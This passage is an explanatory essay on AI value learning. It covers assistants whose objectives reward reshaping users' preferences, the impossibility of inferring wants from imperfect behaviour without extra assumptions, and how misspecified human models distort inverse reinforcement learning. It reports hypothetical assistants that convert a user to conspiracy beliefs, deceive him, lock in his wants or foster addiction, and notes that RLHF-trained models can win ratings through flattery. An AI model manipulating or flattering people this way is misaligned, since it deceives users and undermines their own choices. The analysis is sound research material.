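Carroll and colleagues test this idea with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man they call Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life. The best policy, judged by his initial wants, is to encourage him to start writing and keep encouraging him forever, even though he then rates every step at −10. The assistant changes what Derek wants only as a side effect of giving him what he wanted before.

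Carroll and colleagues consider the outcome undesirable but acknowledge that readers may disagree. Some people would say that R has done nothing wrong, because Derek had accepted in advance that he might be unhappy. Their other point is harder to dismiss, which is that the objective leaves out the later Derek's suffering, so R will recommend poetry however severe that suffering is.

An assistant can also lock in the wants a person starts with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when R learns his reward function, R will keep him one, and if he drifts back to the views he held before, R will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning his reward function may not help, because Bob would ask to stay as he is each time. A therapy chatbot that learned a client's wants while he still endorsed unhealthy habits of thought could reinforce those habits,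 even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

An assistant can change what people want without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooperative cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whatever task she does. She starts out caring only about carrying plates of soup, but putting a single onion in a pot would move her preferences halfway towards onions. A robot that serves her initial wants has a reason to stop her from picking up an onion, while one that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until she comes to like onions. Each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so she would then have more to enjoy.

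### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that R could have when θ can change. The table gives R's best policy under each, assuming that Bob starts with his original wants and that R looks more than two steps ahead.

| Objective | Wants that judge each step | With Bob, R | With Derek, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | converts him | does nothing |
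| Final reward | Those held at the end | converts him | encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | does nothing | encourages him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had by then if R had done nothing | does nothing | encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but R must not alter how his wants develop | does nothing | does nothing |
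| Myopic reward | Those held now, with no regard for later steps | does nothing | encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One θ that the designer considers correct | depends on the θ | depends on the θ |
| ParetoUD | Every θ he could come to have | does nothing | does nothing |

Final reward has some appeal because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it gives R the most freedom to manipulate. R would convert Bob even if it had only one step, since the converted Bob would rate the conversion at 100. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues stress that the similarity is loose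 and rests on several simplifications.

Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting the standard develop as it would have without R. This means R can't help someone become wiser than she would have been anyway. It doesn't protect Derek either, because he would have kept his ambition without R, so the ambition remains the standard.

Under constrained real-time reward, R may not alter how H's wants develop. This rules out conversion, but it can also rule out almost everything else R might do, and it would be an odd objective for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. Privileged reward requires the designer to know which θ is right. One version is Yudkowsky's idea of acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Even a well-chosen θ can lead R to move the person's wants away from it, as happened with Derek's ambition.

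The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise in which people deciding on behalf of their future selves take a weighted average of what those selves value. For Bob, let w be the weight of his original wants and 1 − w the weight of his wants as a conspiracy theorist. Showing him a conspiracy theory is worth 100 − 200w per step, and doing nothing is worth 110w − 100. R should leave him alone only if w is above 20/31, or about 65 percent. With equal weights, R would convert him. Carroll and colleagues consider the approach real progress, but they point out that it doesn't settle how to choose the weights and that plans may become inconsistent if people choose new weights at each decision. To protect Bob while still letting the trainer nudge Diana, a designer would need different weights for two cases with identical numbers.

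### How far ahead the machine looks

Influencing Bob was worthwhile only if R looked at least three steps ahead, so a designer might hope to prevent such influence by making R short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues say there is an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal for R's objective changes how a person's wants develop, compared with R doing nothing. This includes changes that are only side effects.

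They prove that real-time reward can lead to influence incentives in a broad class of cases. In these cases, there are two possible reward functions and nothing happens by chance. The person's wants change only if R takes a certain action, and the change is permanent. Let g₀ be the highest long-run average reward per step that R can earn without changing her wants, and g₁ the highest it can earn after changing them, as rated by her new wants. If g₁ is greater than g₀ and R looks far enough ahead, every optimal policy changes her wants.

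The proof compares a one-off loss with a recurring gain. R may lose a lot of reward by bringing about the change, but the amount is fixed. Afterwards R gains g₁ − g₀ per step on average, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss, however small that difference is. Bob's case doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because he can go back to his old views, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, R loses 110 at the first step and gains 90 at each later one. The theorem applies whether the new wants are wise or foolish, because it depends only on how highly the person with those wants will rate what R can give her.

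A short horizon removes such long-term strategies, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. Suppose a user enjoys clickbait once and then becomes disillusioned with all her recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will account for the loss of trust and avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn to make users addicted.

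It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system chose one recommendation at a time, but each prediction covered the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the behaviour of users who have seen its recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. They add that inaccurate predictions and changing conditions may prevent this in practice.

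### A veto for every self

ParetoUD takes a different approach from the other objectives. Instead of picking one self as the judge, it lets R act only if none of the person's possible selves would object. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could come to have,

where EU_θ is the total reward that R can expect when r_θ judges every step. R then picks a policy that passes this test and that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. The "Pareto" in the name refers to this second requirement. The test doesn't involve adding or comparing the ratings of different selves, so it works even if they have no common scale.

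Carroll and colleagues illustrate the test with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. R can persuade Taylor to take up either career. Whichever career Taylor takes up, the future Taylor would prefer it to the other, but both possible future Taylors agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. Under the test, R may therefore encourage either career, and its designers would need a further rule to choose between them.

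Philosophers have discussed similar tests for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges herself better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of having been manipulated, and asks that she approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends his condition to many steps and to every self that R could bring about.

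The test protects Bob and leaves Derek alone, but it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana, since the tired Diana objects. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. The problem grows with R's abilities, because the more ways R has of changing a person, the more selves she could come to have, and any of them can veto a policy. A very persuasive assistant could probably produce someone who objected to almost anything, even if it never intended to, so the test would forbid it to do things that a less persuasive assistant could do freely. If no policy passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

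### How much do people's wants move?

Bob and Derek are invented, so they show only what could go wrong. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports experimental evidence that people's judgements shift over days. Participants repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life a transplant would add and how much the patient used to drink. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people wouldn't recognise them.

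Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, their answers to a repeated comparison changed about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the comparison involved difficult trade-offs. These figures are shares of answers, not of people, and they combine answers the same person gave minutes apart with answers given days apart. Much of the change could be due to inattention.

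Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed. Noise at a constant rate wouldn't have this effect, which suggests that some people did change how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, while others varied without any clear direction. Someone who uses fewer features may have worked out what matters to her, or she may have become bored with the task. R should follow the change if she has worked out what matters and ignore it if she is bored, but it may not be able to tell which is true from her choices alone. Models trained to predict people's answers had error rates 5 to 16 percent higher for unstable participants than for stable ones.

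*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites two large Facebook experiments on the effects of technology. In one, researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users, and the emotions those users expressed in their own posts shifted. In the other, people who stopped using Facebook for a period before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

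These experiments show that a platform can affect its users' moods and politics, but not that a system learned on its own that changing people's wants was profitable, which is what the theory predicts. Carroll and colleagues regard clickbait and chatbot flattery as documented cases of undesirable influence that fit the theory. Both can arise when a system optimizes only over a short horizon. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommender systems had also found harmful long-term strategies.

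Another doubt is whether such changes are changes in wants at all. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that it is better to explain behaviour by stable tastes and changing circumstances. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because she's full hasn't changed her values, and someone who gives up a food after reading about its risks may have changed only her beliefs. Russell's account of people who are still learning what they like is similar. Carroll and colleagues agree that, ideally, R should treat hunger and beliefs separately from preferences. But existing methods of learning rewards don't, so R will infer changing reward functions even if the underlying preferences stay the same. Even if Bob's values never changed and R altered only his beliefs, R still deceived him, and a modeller would have to make sure that R gained nothing by doing so.

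### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran assume that preference change is natural and that any assistant will affect it. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction in real situations. In their proposal, R estimates a person's well-being and tries to increase it, within five limits on how it may change her.

- Inner coherence: R must not cause too much conflict between her short-term urges, her practical goals, her identity and her values.
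- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she must not regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- Bounded influence: R must not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: R must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure R is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing her expected preferences under R's policy with those under a baseline policy. The distance between the two must stay below one limit at every step, and the sum of the distances must stay below another. The baseline could be inaction, but for a teaching assistant it could be a human tutor, so that R could change a student as much as a good teacher would.

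These limits can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which no rule based on their payoffs could do, because the recommender gives Bob false beliefs and the trainer gives Diana none. Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, since he is content once he has converted, and bounded influence alone can't tell the two cases apart if R moves both people equally far. Derek's assistant would fail on reflective endorsement, because he ends up hating his life as a poet. A harder case for the proposal would be an assistant that slowly gave someone tastes that were easier to satisfy, without telling her anything false, and left her satisfied. Only the limits on the size and speed of the change would clearly restrict this assistant, and Kanwal and Tran don't say how large those should be.

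They deliberately leave such choices open and acknowledge that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements. They also note that comparing people with how they would have developed undisturbed gives the wrong answer for someone with an addiction, because it may be right to influence that person a great deal. Their paper is a sketch with no algorithm or experiments. R would also have to estimate preferences and beliefs that it can't observe.

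Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no definitive account of what is optimal for a person whose wants change, but they are cautiously optimistic that R could do without one. People manage without a theory when they help friends whose wants are changing, and most of those involved find the help acceptable. Societies likewise hold elections despite proofs that no voting system can have every desirable property. The comparison with friends is weaker for very capable machines, because a friend can seldom remake what someone wants and usually isn't rewarded for doing so.

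An assistance game could adopt this suggestion by giving H preferences about how R may change her. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible extension, since a DR-MDP can express such preferences only indirectly. H could then object to manipulation itself as well as to its results. But these preferences can change too. With her first instruction, Alice tried to settle in advance which of her later wishes the assistant should obey. If she withdraws it, R has to decide whether she has reconsidered or is just hungry.

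## Can wants be inferred from the behaviour of someone who makes mistakes?

Even if H has a reward function that never changes, R still has to infer it from what she does, which depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. A chess player who loses her queen may have overlooked a threat or may be letting a child win, and R can't tell which from the move alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out the wants and the mistakes together. They call the rule that turns a person's wants into behaviour her planner. A planner p takes a reward function r and produces a policy π, so that

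p(r) = π.

The planner contains all of H's skill, biases and blind spots, much like the psychological shell around the inner rational agent. A modeller who assumes Boltzmann rationality has chosen a planner for H in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine has to find one, and it may consider any pair (p, r) compatible with H's behaviour, meaning that p(r) = π. They make this task as easy as they can by assuming that the machine already knows what H would do in every possible situation.

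### Five explanations of a lost game

Suppose R has watched H in two chess positions. In one, she took an undefended rook. In the other, she took a pawn, which allowed her opponent to capture her queen, and she lost the game. The natural explanation is that she wants to win but looks only one move ahead. The table lists four other explanations.

| What H wants | How she chooses a move | How R should help next time |
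|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks one move ahead and picks what seems best for her wants | Warn her about the queen |
| To lose | Looks one move ahead and picks what seems worst for her wants | Help her lose |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of moves | It makes no difference |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move she wants most | Let her take the pawn again |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move she wants least | Keep her from taking the rook or the pawn |

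All five explanations predict that she takes the rook and then the pawn. In the second row, she wants to lose but does whatever looks worst for that goal, so she wins material. If she wins her next ten games, that explanation will have predicted those wins too.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that such alternatives always exist. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that −p(r) = p(−r). If p and r explain H's behaviour, so that p(r) = π, then −p and −r explain it equally well, because −p(−r) = p(r) = π. The second explanation attributes exactly the opposite wants to her.

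The last three rows don't depend on chess either. Whatever H's policy is, R can suppose that she has no preferences and just follows it. R can also suppose that she is perfectly rational and maximises a reward function that gives 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for any other. Or R can reverse the sign of that reward function and suppose that she is perfectly anti-rational and minimises it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs of planner and reward function degenerate.

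A planner that ignores what H wants produces the same policy from any reward function, so every reward function is compatible with everything H does. R can't protect her by hedging. Suppose H gets 1 point for the result she wants and −1 for the other. If R always helps her win and she wants to lose, she ends up 2 points worse off per game than she could have been. If R helps her win half the time and lose the other half, she averages 0 and is 1 point worse off whichever result she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that this is typical. Whatever R does, there is some reward function under which H loses at least half as much as she would from the worst possible mistake.

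### Choosing the simplest explanation

The four alternatives look contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones, a principle called Occam's razor. For example, a list of every position a planet has ever occupied fits the data as well as the law of gravity does, but astronomers prefer the law because it is much simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity, written K, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that favouring simplicity doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs.

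1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute H's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy: K(π) ≤ K(p, r) + c₁, where c₁ is the length of the instruction.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the pair in which H wants nothing. The extra instruction is to follow π and set every reward to 0. If its length is c₂, this pair has a complexity of at most K(π) + c₂.
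3. The pair in which H wants nothing is therefore at most c₁ + c₂ more complex than any other compatible pair, including the simplest. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs.
4. Turning a pair into its opposite takes only a couple of minus signs. The pair in which H wants to lose is about as simple as the pair in which she wants to win.

The length of these instructions depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the intended explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only languages that can express the basic operations briefly. Even then, one pair might be a few characters shorter than its opposite. But this difference could depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list or the smallest, which has nothing to do with H.

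So far, the argument proves only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. The intended pair has to specify which of H's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For the students whose social security numbers influenced their bids, it would have to give the exact size of the effect for each product and each person, whereas a description of behaviour alone needs only the bids.

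People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes contains information about the person who made it, such as her culture and what she has recently been told. R can't find that information in H's behaviour.

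This part of the argument is weaker. For Occam's razor to fail, the intended pair must be not just complex but more complex than the shortest program that reproduces H's behaviour, and that program might contain the intended pair. If wants and planning in H's brain produce her behaviour, the shortest way to describe the behaviour may be to describe them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would contain the same program plus an extra instruction. Similarly, a list of everything that ever happened would fit the evidence for the laws of physics, but few people doubt the laws for that reason.

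But the shortest program would help R only if it divided into wants and planning where people would divide it. A brain may well have many parts that belong clearly to neither. This objection also doesn't affect the opposite pair, because its complexity is close to that of the intended pair whatever the shortest program looks like.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but following a fixed policy takes no longer than computing the policy. Others have suggested to them that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, which each put nearly all the complexity in one of the two, but not a mixture in which H follows a list in half of all situations and wants to do exactly what she does in the other half.

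### What stays ambiguous when H never errs

Some ambiguity would remain even if R knew that H was perfectly rational. Part of it is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding 10 to all of them doesn't change which outcomes she prefers. A more troublesome kind comes from adding to r a term based on any function h of the state:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. It is as if H received a bonus whenever she entered a state and paid it back when she left. Over a whole sequence of states the bonuses cancel, except for −h(s₀), which depends only on where she started. Since no choice of hers affects that term, she behaves the same way under r and r′. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is as far as expert behaviour alone can narrow down the reward function.

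The difference between r and r′ matters when the environment changes, because the bonuses may no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey research on this problem in machine learning and economics. They give the example of a self-driving car that learns a reward function from city traffic. If the learned rewards partly reflect how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in town and badly in the countryside.

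The two main remedies are to watch H in different environments and to fix some of the rewards in advance. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a rational agent in two environments identifies its rewards up to a constant, provided the environments respond to its actions in sufficiently different ways. Fixing rewards reduces the number of unknowns. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, H's choice probabilities supply |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, but the reward function has |S||A| unknowns. Economists often fill the gap by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. For example, a model of people who read serialised fiction sets the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong, even if the model fits the readers' behaviour perfectly.

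Watching H in more environments can't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they already assume the machine knows what she would do in every environment. If R has to allow for mistakes of an unknown kind, it needs an assumption about those mistakes to infer what H wants.

### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative" for such assumptions, which include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further premise. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and where others have gone wrong, and so must already share some normative assumptions. Armstrong later set out a research agenda for working out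 a person's preferences with the help of such assumptions.

One could look at how H reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if his two cards are the remaining tens, one of 990 possible hands, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence to mean that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

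If Alice were a computer program, R could read her code. She wants the money if the code estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, and she wants Bob if it estimates them from his manner and calls when they are below one half. But this works only if the part of the code labelled as an estimate of her chances really is one. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so R would have to assume which activity represents a belief and which represents a want. Brain scans could show what the activity correlates with, but R would still have to decide what to count as wanting.

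Most proposals still infer wants from behaviour, but make the necessary assumption at a different point. Rohin Shah and co-authors (2019) studied how to learn people's biases together with their rewards, using tasks whose rewards R already knows. R could watch H play chess for a prize, learn what kinds of mistakes she makes, and assume she makes the same kinds when it infers what she wants in other areas.

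Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that uses a known reward in a similar way. Rust and his co-authors assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. From this assumption and some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, they inferred what the servers believed about their chances when they served in different directions. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. We can reasonably assume that professionals want to win, but if we assumed the same about a father going easy on his young daughter, we would wrongly infer that he had badly distorted beliefs about his own serve.

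R has to assume that it knows H's reward in the practice tasks, and her behaviour there can't confirm this. It must also assume that her biases carry over to other tasks. R can partly check this second assumption by testing its predictions of her behaviour in further tasks with known rewards, but not in tasks like choosing a career or a medical treatment, where nobody knows her reward function in advance.

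An alternative is to assume that H is nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method, then under anonymous review, a promising first try. It starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. Under this assumption, R is unlikely to conclude that the chess player is trying to lose and failing, since such a player would be as irrational as possible. But R becomes more likely to accept another wrong explanation, that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes, because that would make her perfectly rational. R therefore also needs a reason to think that people don't have wants like that. R can't check the near-rationality assumption against behaviour, because H's behaviour looks nearly rational under some reward functions and far from rational under others.

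### Putting a limit on the mistakes

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid modelling how people go wrong. They assume only that R knows an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes. For someone with limit ε, R keeps every reward function under which her behaviour earns at most ε less than the best possible policy. R does this for several people and keeps only the reward functions that pass for all of them.

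A small limit on how far the chess player can fall short of optimal behaviour rules out the explanation that they want to lose, because someone who wanted to lose could do much better than take a free rook. Kim and colleagues prove that each additional person can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions or leave it unchanged. They also prove that R can approximately recover the set that a perfect demonstrator would have given it, even if nobody it watches is close to perfect. This requires that the people together expose every seriously wrong reward function, and that some fall short by almost as much as their limits allow. In some cases the paper constructs, this method succeeds but one based on Boltzmann rationality leads to a wrong reward function.

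R's inferences depend mostly on the limits. If R sets H's limit too low, it may discard her true reward function, and if it sets the limit too high, it learns little. H's behaviour can't show whether the limit is right, because the reward she loses through mistakes depends on the reward function R is trying to find. A reward function that is the same everywhere satisfies any limit, whatever H does, because no action loses any reward. No observations could therefore contradict the limits. Kim and colleagues recognise that such empty reward functions are a problem and add further requirements to avoid them.

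Their method also assumes that the people R watches all have the same true reward function. This makes sense if they are all trying to do the same job, but it is less helpful to an assistant trying to learn how H's wants differ from other people's.

### Mistakes as the cost of thinking

Another approach treats apparent mistakes as reasonable ways to save time and effort. A person who looks only one move ahead, for example, may be making good use of a limited brain. Resource-rational models assume that people do the best they can given the time and effort it takes to think or gather information. R then has to infer how much that time and effort matter to the person, as well as the rewards.

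Rawat and Rust describe a method of this type by William Hoiles and colleagues, who applied it to comments on YouTube. In their model, people first decide how much attention to pay and then act on what they have noticed. The method tests whether any combination of rewards and attention costs could explain the choices, and if so, estimates both. The data can therefore refute this model, but not Kim and colleagues' limits. Even if the model passes, R still has to assume that people really are optimising in this way.

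The Boltzmann formula shows how much can depend on that assumption. Suppose H chooses coffee on nine mornings out of ten and tea on the tenth. The formula fits this well, but Rawat and Rust's survey contains three explanations of why choices might follow it. In the first, the tea is an error, and R should always bring coffee. In the second, which economists usually adopt, H had a reason they couldn't observe, so she really wanted tea that morning and R should ask her each day. In the third, learning about the options takes effort, so she may have picked up the tea without looking closely, and R should point out which pot is which. For a single choice like this, all three can lead to exactly the same probabilities.

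Armstrong and Mindermann doubt a more ambitious version, which would explain human biases as the best use of limited computation in the environment where people evolved. They think this would be extremely hard to do. It would also assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

### Asking her

H could tell R that she was trying to win and didn't see the threat to her queen. For many purposes this is the obvious solution, and a practical assistant would surely use it. Rawat and Rust note that there has been relatively little work on inferring rewards from the choices of people with limited rationality, so R may need as much explanation from H as it can get.

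However, H's speech is also behaviour that R has to interpret. If she follows a fixed list of actions, the list can include sentences. If she wants to lose but always does what least satisfies her wants, she will tell R that she wants to win, because R will then try to stop her from losing. All the explanations in the table can account for what she says as easily as for how she plays.

Once R assumes that people usually mean what they say and that it understands their words, it can treat speech as evidence of what they want. This assumption is also normative, but it rules out all four of the wrong explanations at once. R can check whether H's words match her actions, and a mismatch would show that something was wrong. A match wouldn't prove that she was sincere, because the wrong explanations also predict a match.

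People can also be sincere and mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that the order of questions can change what values they report. The chess player can tell that she missed a threat once her queen is captured. When someone honestly gives two different prices for the same mug, nothing comparable shows which price is the mistake.

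## How much does a wrong model of human decisions matter?

To infer what H wants, R must assume something about how she makes mistakes, and that assumption will never be exactly right. Some wrong assumptions do little harm, but others make R's estimate of what she wants worse the longer it watches her.

Suppose H can have a snack now, worth 6 to her, or wait for a meal worth 10. She halves the value of anything delayed, so the meal seems worth only 5 when she chooses. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, she takes the snack 73 percent of the time. R knows the meal's value and must estimate the snack's, but assumes that H is patient. A patient person would take the snack that often only if it were worth 11, so R infers that value. R's estimate is still rough after ten choices, but after ten thousand R is almost certain that the snack is worth about 11 to H, when it is actually worth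 6.

Random error doesn't have this effect. A patient H with the same β would take the snack about 2 percent of the time, and with enough observations R would correctly value the snack at 6. Even if R wrongly assumed that β was 2, it would value the snack at 8, which is too high but still below the value of the meal.

R can't tell from H's choices that she is impatient, because a patient person who valued the snack at 11 would make the same choices. R would notice the problem only if it also asked her today what to order for tomorrow. Both options would then be delayed, so she would value the snack at 3 and the meal at 5, and would usually pick the meal. If R orders for her without asking, it will choose the snack and leave her 4 points worse off.

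### Small errors and large ones

A human model is misspecified if it doesn't match how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Their R picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They define the model's error as its divergence from H, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

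Their first result is discouraging. They prove that, for any task with a continuous range of actions and any set of observations, a human could differ from R's model by as little as one likes, in every situation and for every θ, and R's squared error in θ could still be more than half the largest possible.

In their example, H picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ). High numbers earn the most reward if θ is near 1, and low numbers do if it is near 0. If R sees her pick 0.9 and assumes she is Boltzmann rational, it infers a θ near 1. But people with a θ below 0.001 might be about a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval around 0.9 than R's model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, even these people hardly ever pick from it, so the model still predicts everyone's choices almost perfectly. Yet anyone who does pick from it almost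 certainly has a θ below 0.001.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her bias has to affect precisely the actions that R happened to observe and none of their neighbours. They prove a more hopeful result for people whose choices satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her towards vanilla. Under this condition,

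E[(θ̂ − θ)²] ≤ (2/c) · D,

where θ̂ is R's estimate, D is the average divergence between H and R's model in the situations she encounters, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the limit on the error. However, they also found a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

For an H whose discount factor is γ when R assumes γ̃, they prove that

D ≤ 2 · |A| · r_max · |γ̃ − γ| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ)),

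where |A| is the number of actions and r_max the largest possible reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, this allows a divergence of 50. H's typical action could then be e⁵⁰ times less likely under R's model than it really is, so the formula guarantees very little unless the two discount factors almost agree.

Their experimental results were better than the formula requires. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a goal, whose value R had to infer, or settle for a closer stopping point worth 1. The person moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were impatient, but small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred value. The same held in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where R had to infer the pad's location.

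To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. R then inferred the landing pad's location using a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation. The larger the imitation's share of the mixture, the more accurate R's inference was.

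This is good evidence that improving a human model can help, but the test was easy. R had only one number to infer, and every new mixture moved straight towards the correct model. Researchers who don't already have the correct model may fix one bias and leave another, which could mislead R more once the first no longer offsets it.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in three common human models still let R infer an acceptable reward function from unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

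| R's human model | R finds the best policies if | R ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality: H always takes a best action | the model is exactly right and H takes every best action sometimes | no condition is enough |
| Boltzmann rationality | H takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy: H trades reward against keeping her choices varied | no simple condition is known | nothing but the weight on variety is wrong |

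The weaker standard under Boltzmann rationality allows H to make far more mistakes than the formula predicts, and in different places, as long as the best action remains her most frequent one. Carelessness about the snack therefore does no lasting harm, but impatience does, because the impatient H takes the snack most often although the meal is better for her.

But knowing the best policy may not be enough. If that policy becomes unavailable, perhaps because the restaurant closes, R has to choose among the others and may rank them wrongly.

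None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how H's actions change the world. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give R a nearly correct ranking of policies, but they left the question for later work.

### Almost right about patience

A small error in R's assumptions can lead to a large error in the reward function it infers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unless R's discount factor is identical to H's, R may infer a reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, however close the two factors are. The same is true if R is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

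The cause is that H's behaviour can't reveal a bonus for entering a state when a loss on leaving cancels it. The size of the loss needed to cancel the bonus depends on the discount factor. Suppose H's is 0.90 and R believes it is 0.91. R could infer that H gains 910 by entering the kitchen and loses 1,000 by leaving it one step later. R would calculate that these cancel, since 0.91 × 1,000 is 910, and so are consistent with everything H does. But at 0.90 the loss counts for only 900. A machine that planned with this reward function and the correct discount factor would find a net gain of 10 in every visit to the kitchen, and would keep sending her there. If R believed the factor was 0.901, a bonus and a loss about ten times larger would produce the same net gain.

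Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in behaviour can reverse what R infers. This holds for every human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including Boltzmann rationality. Suppose H values tea 0.001 more than coffee. With β at 1, she chooses tea 50.025 percent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975 percent of the time. An error of 0.05 percentage points is enough for R to confuse the two people.

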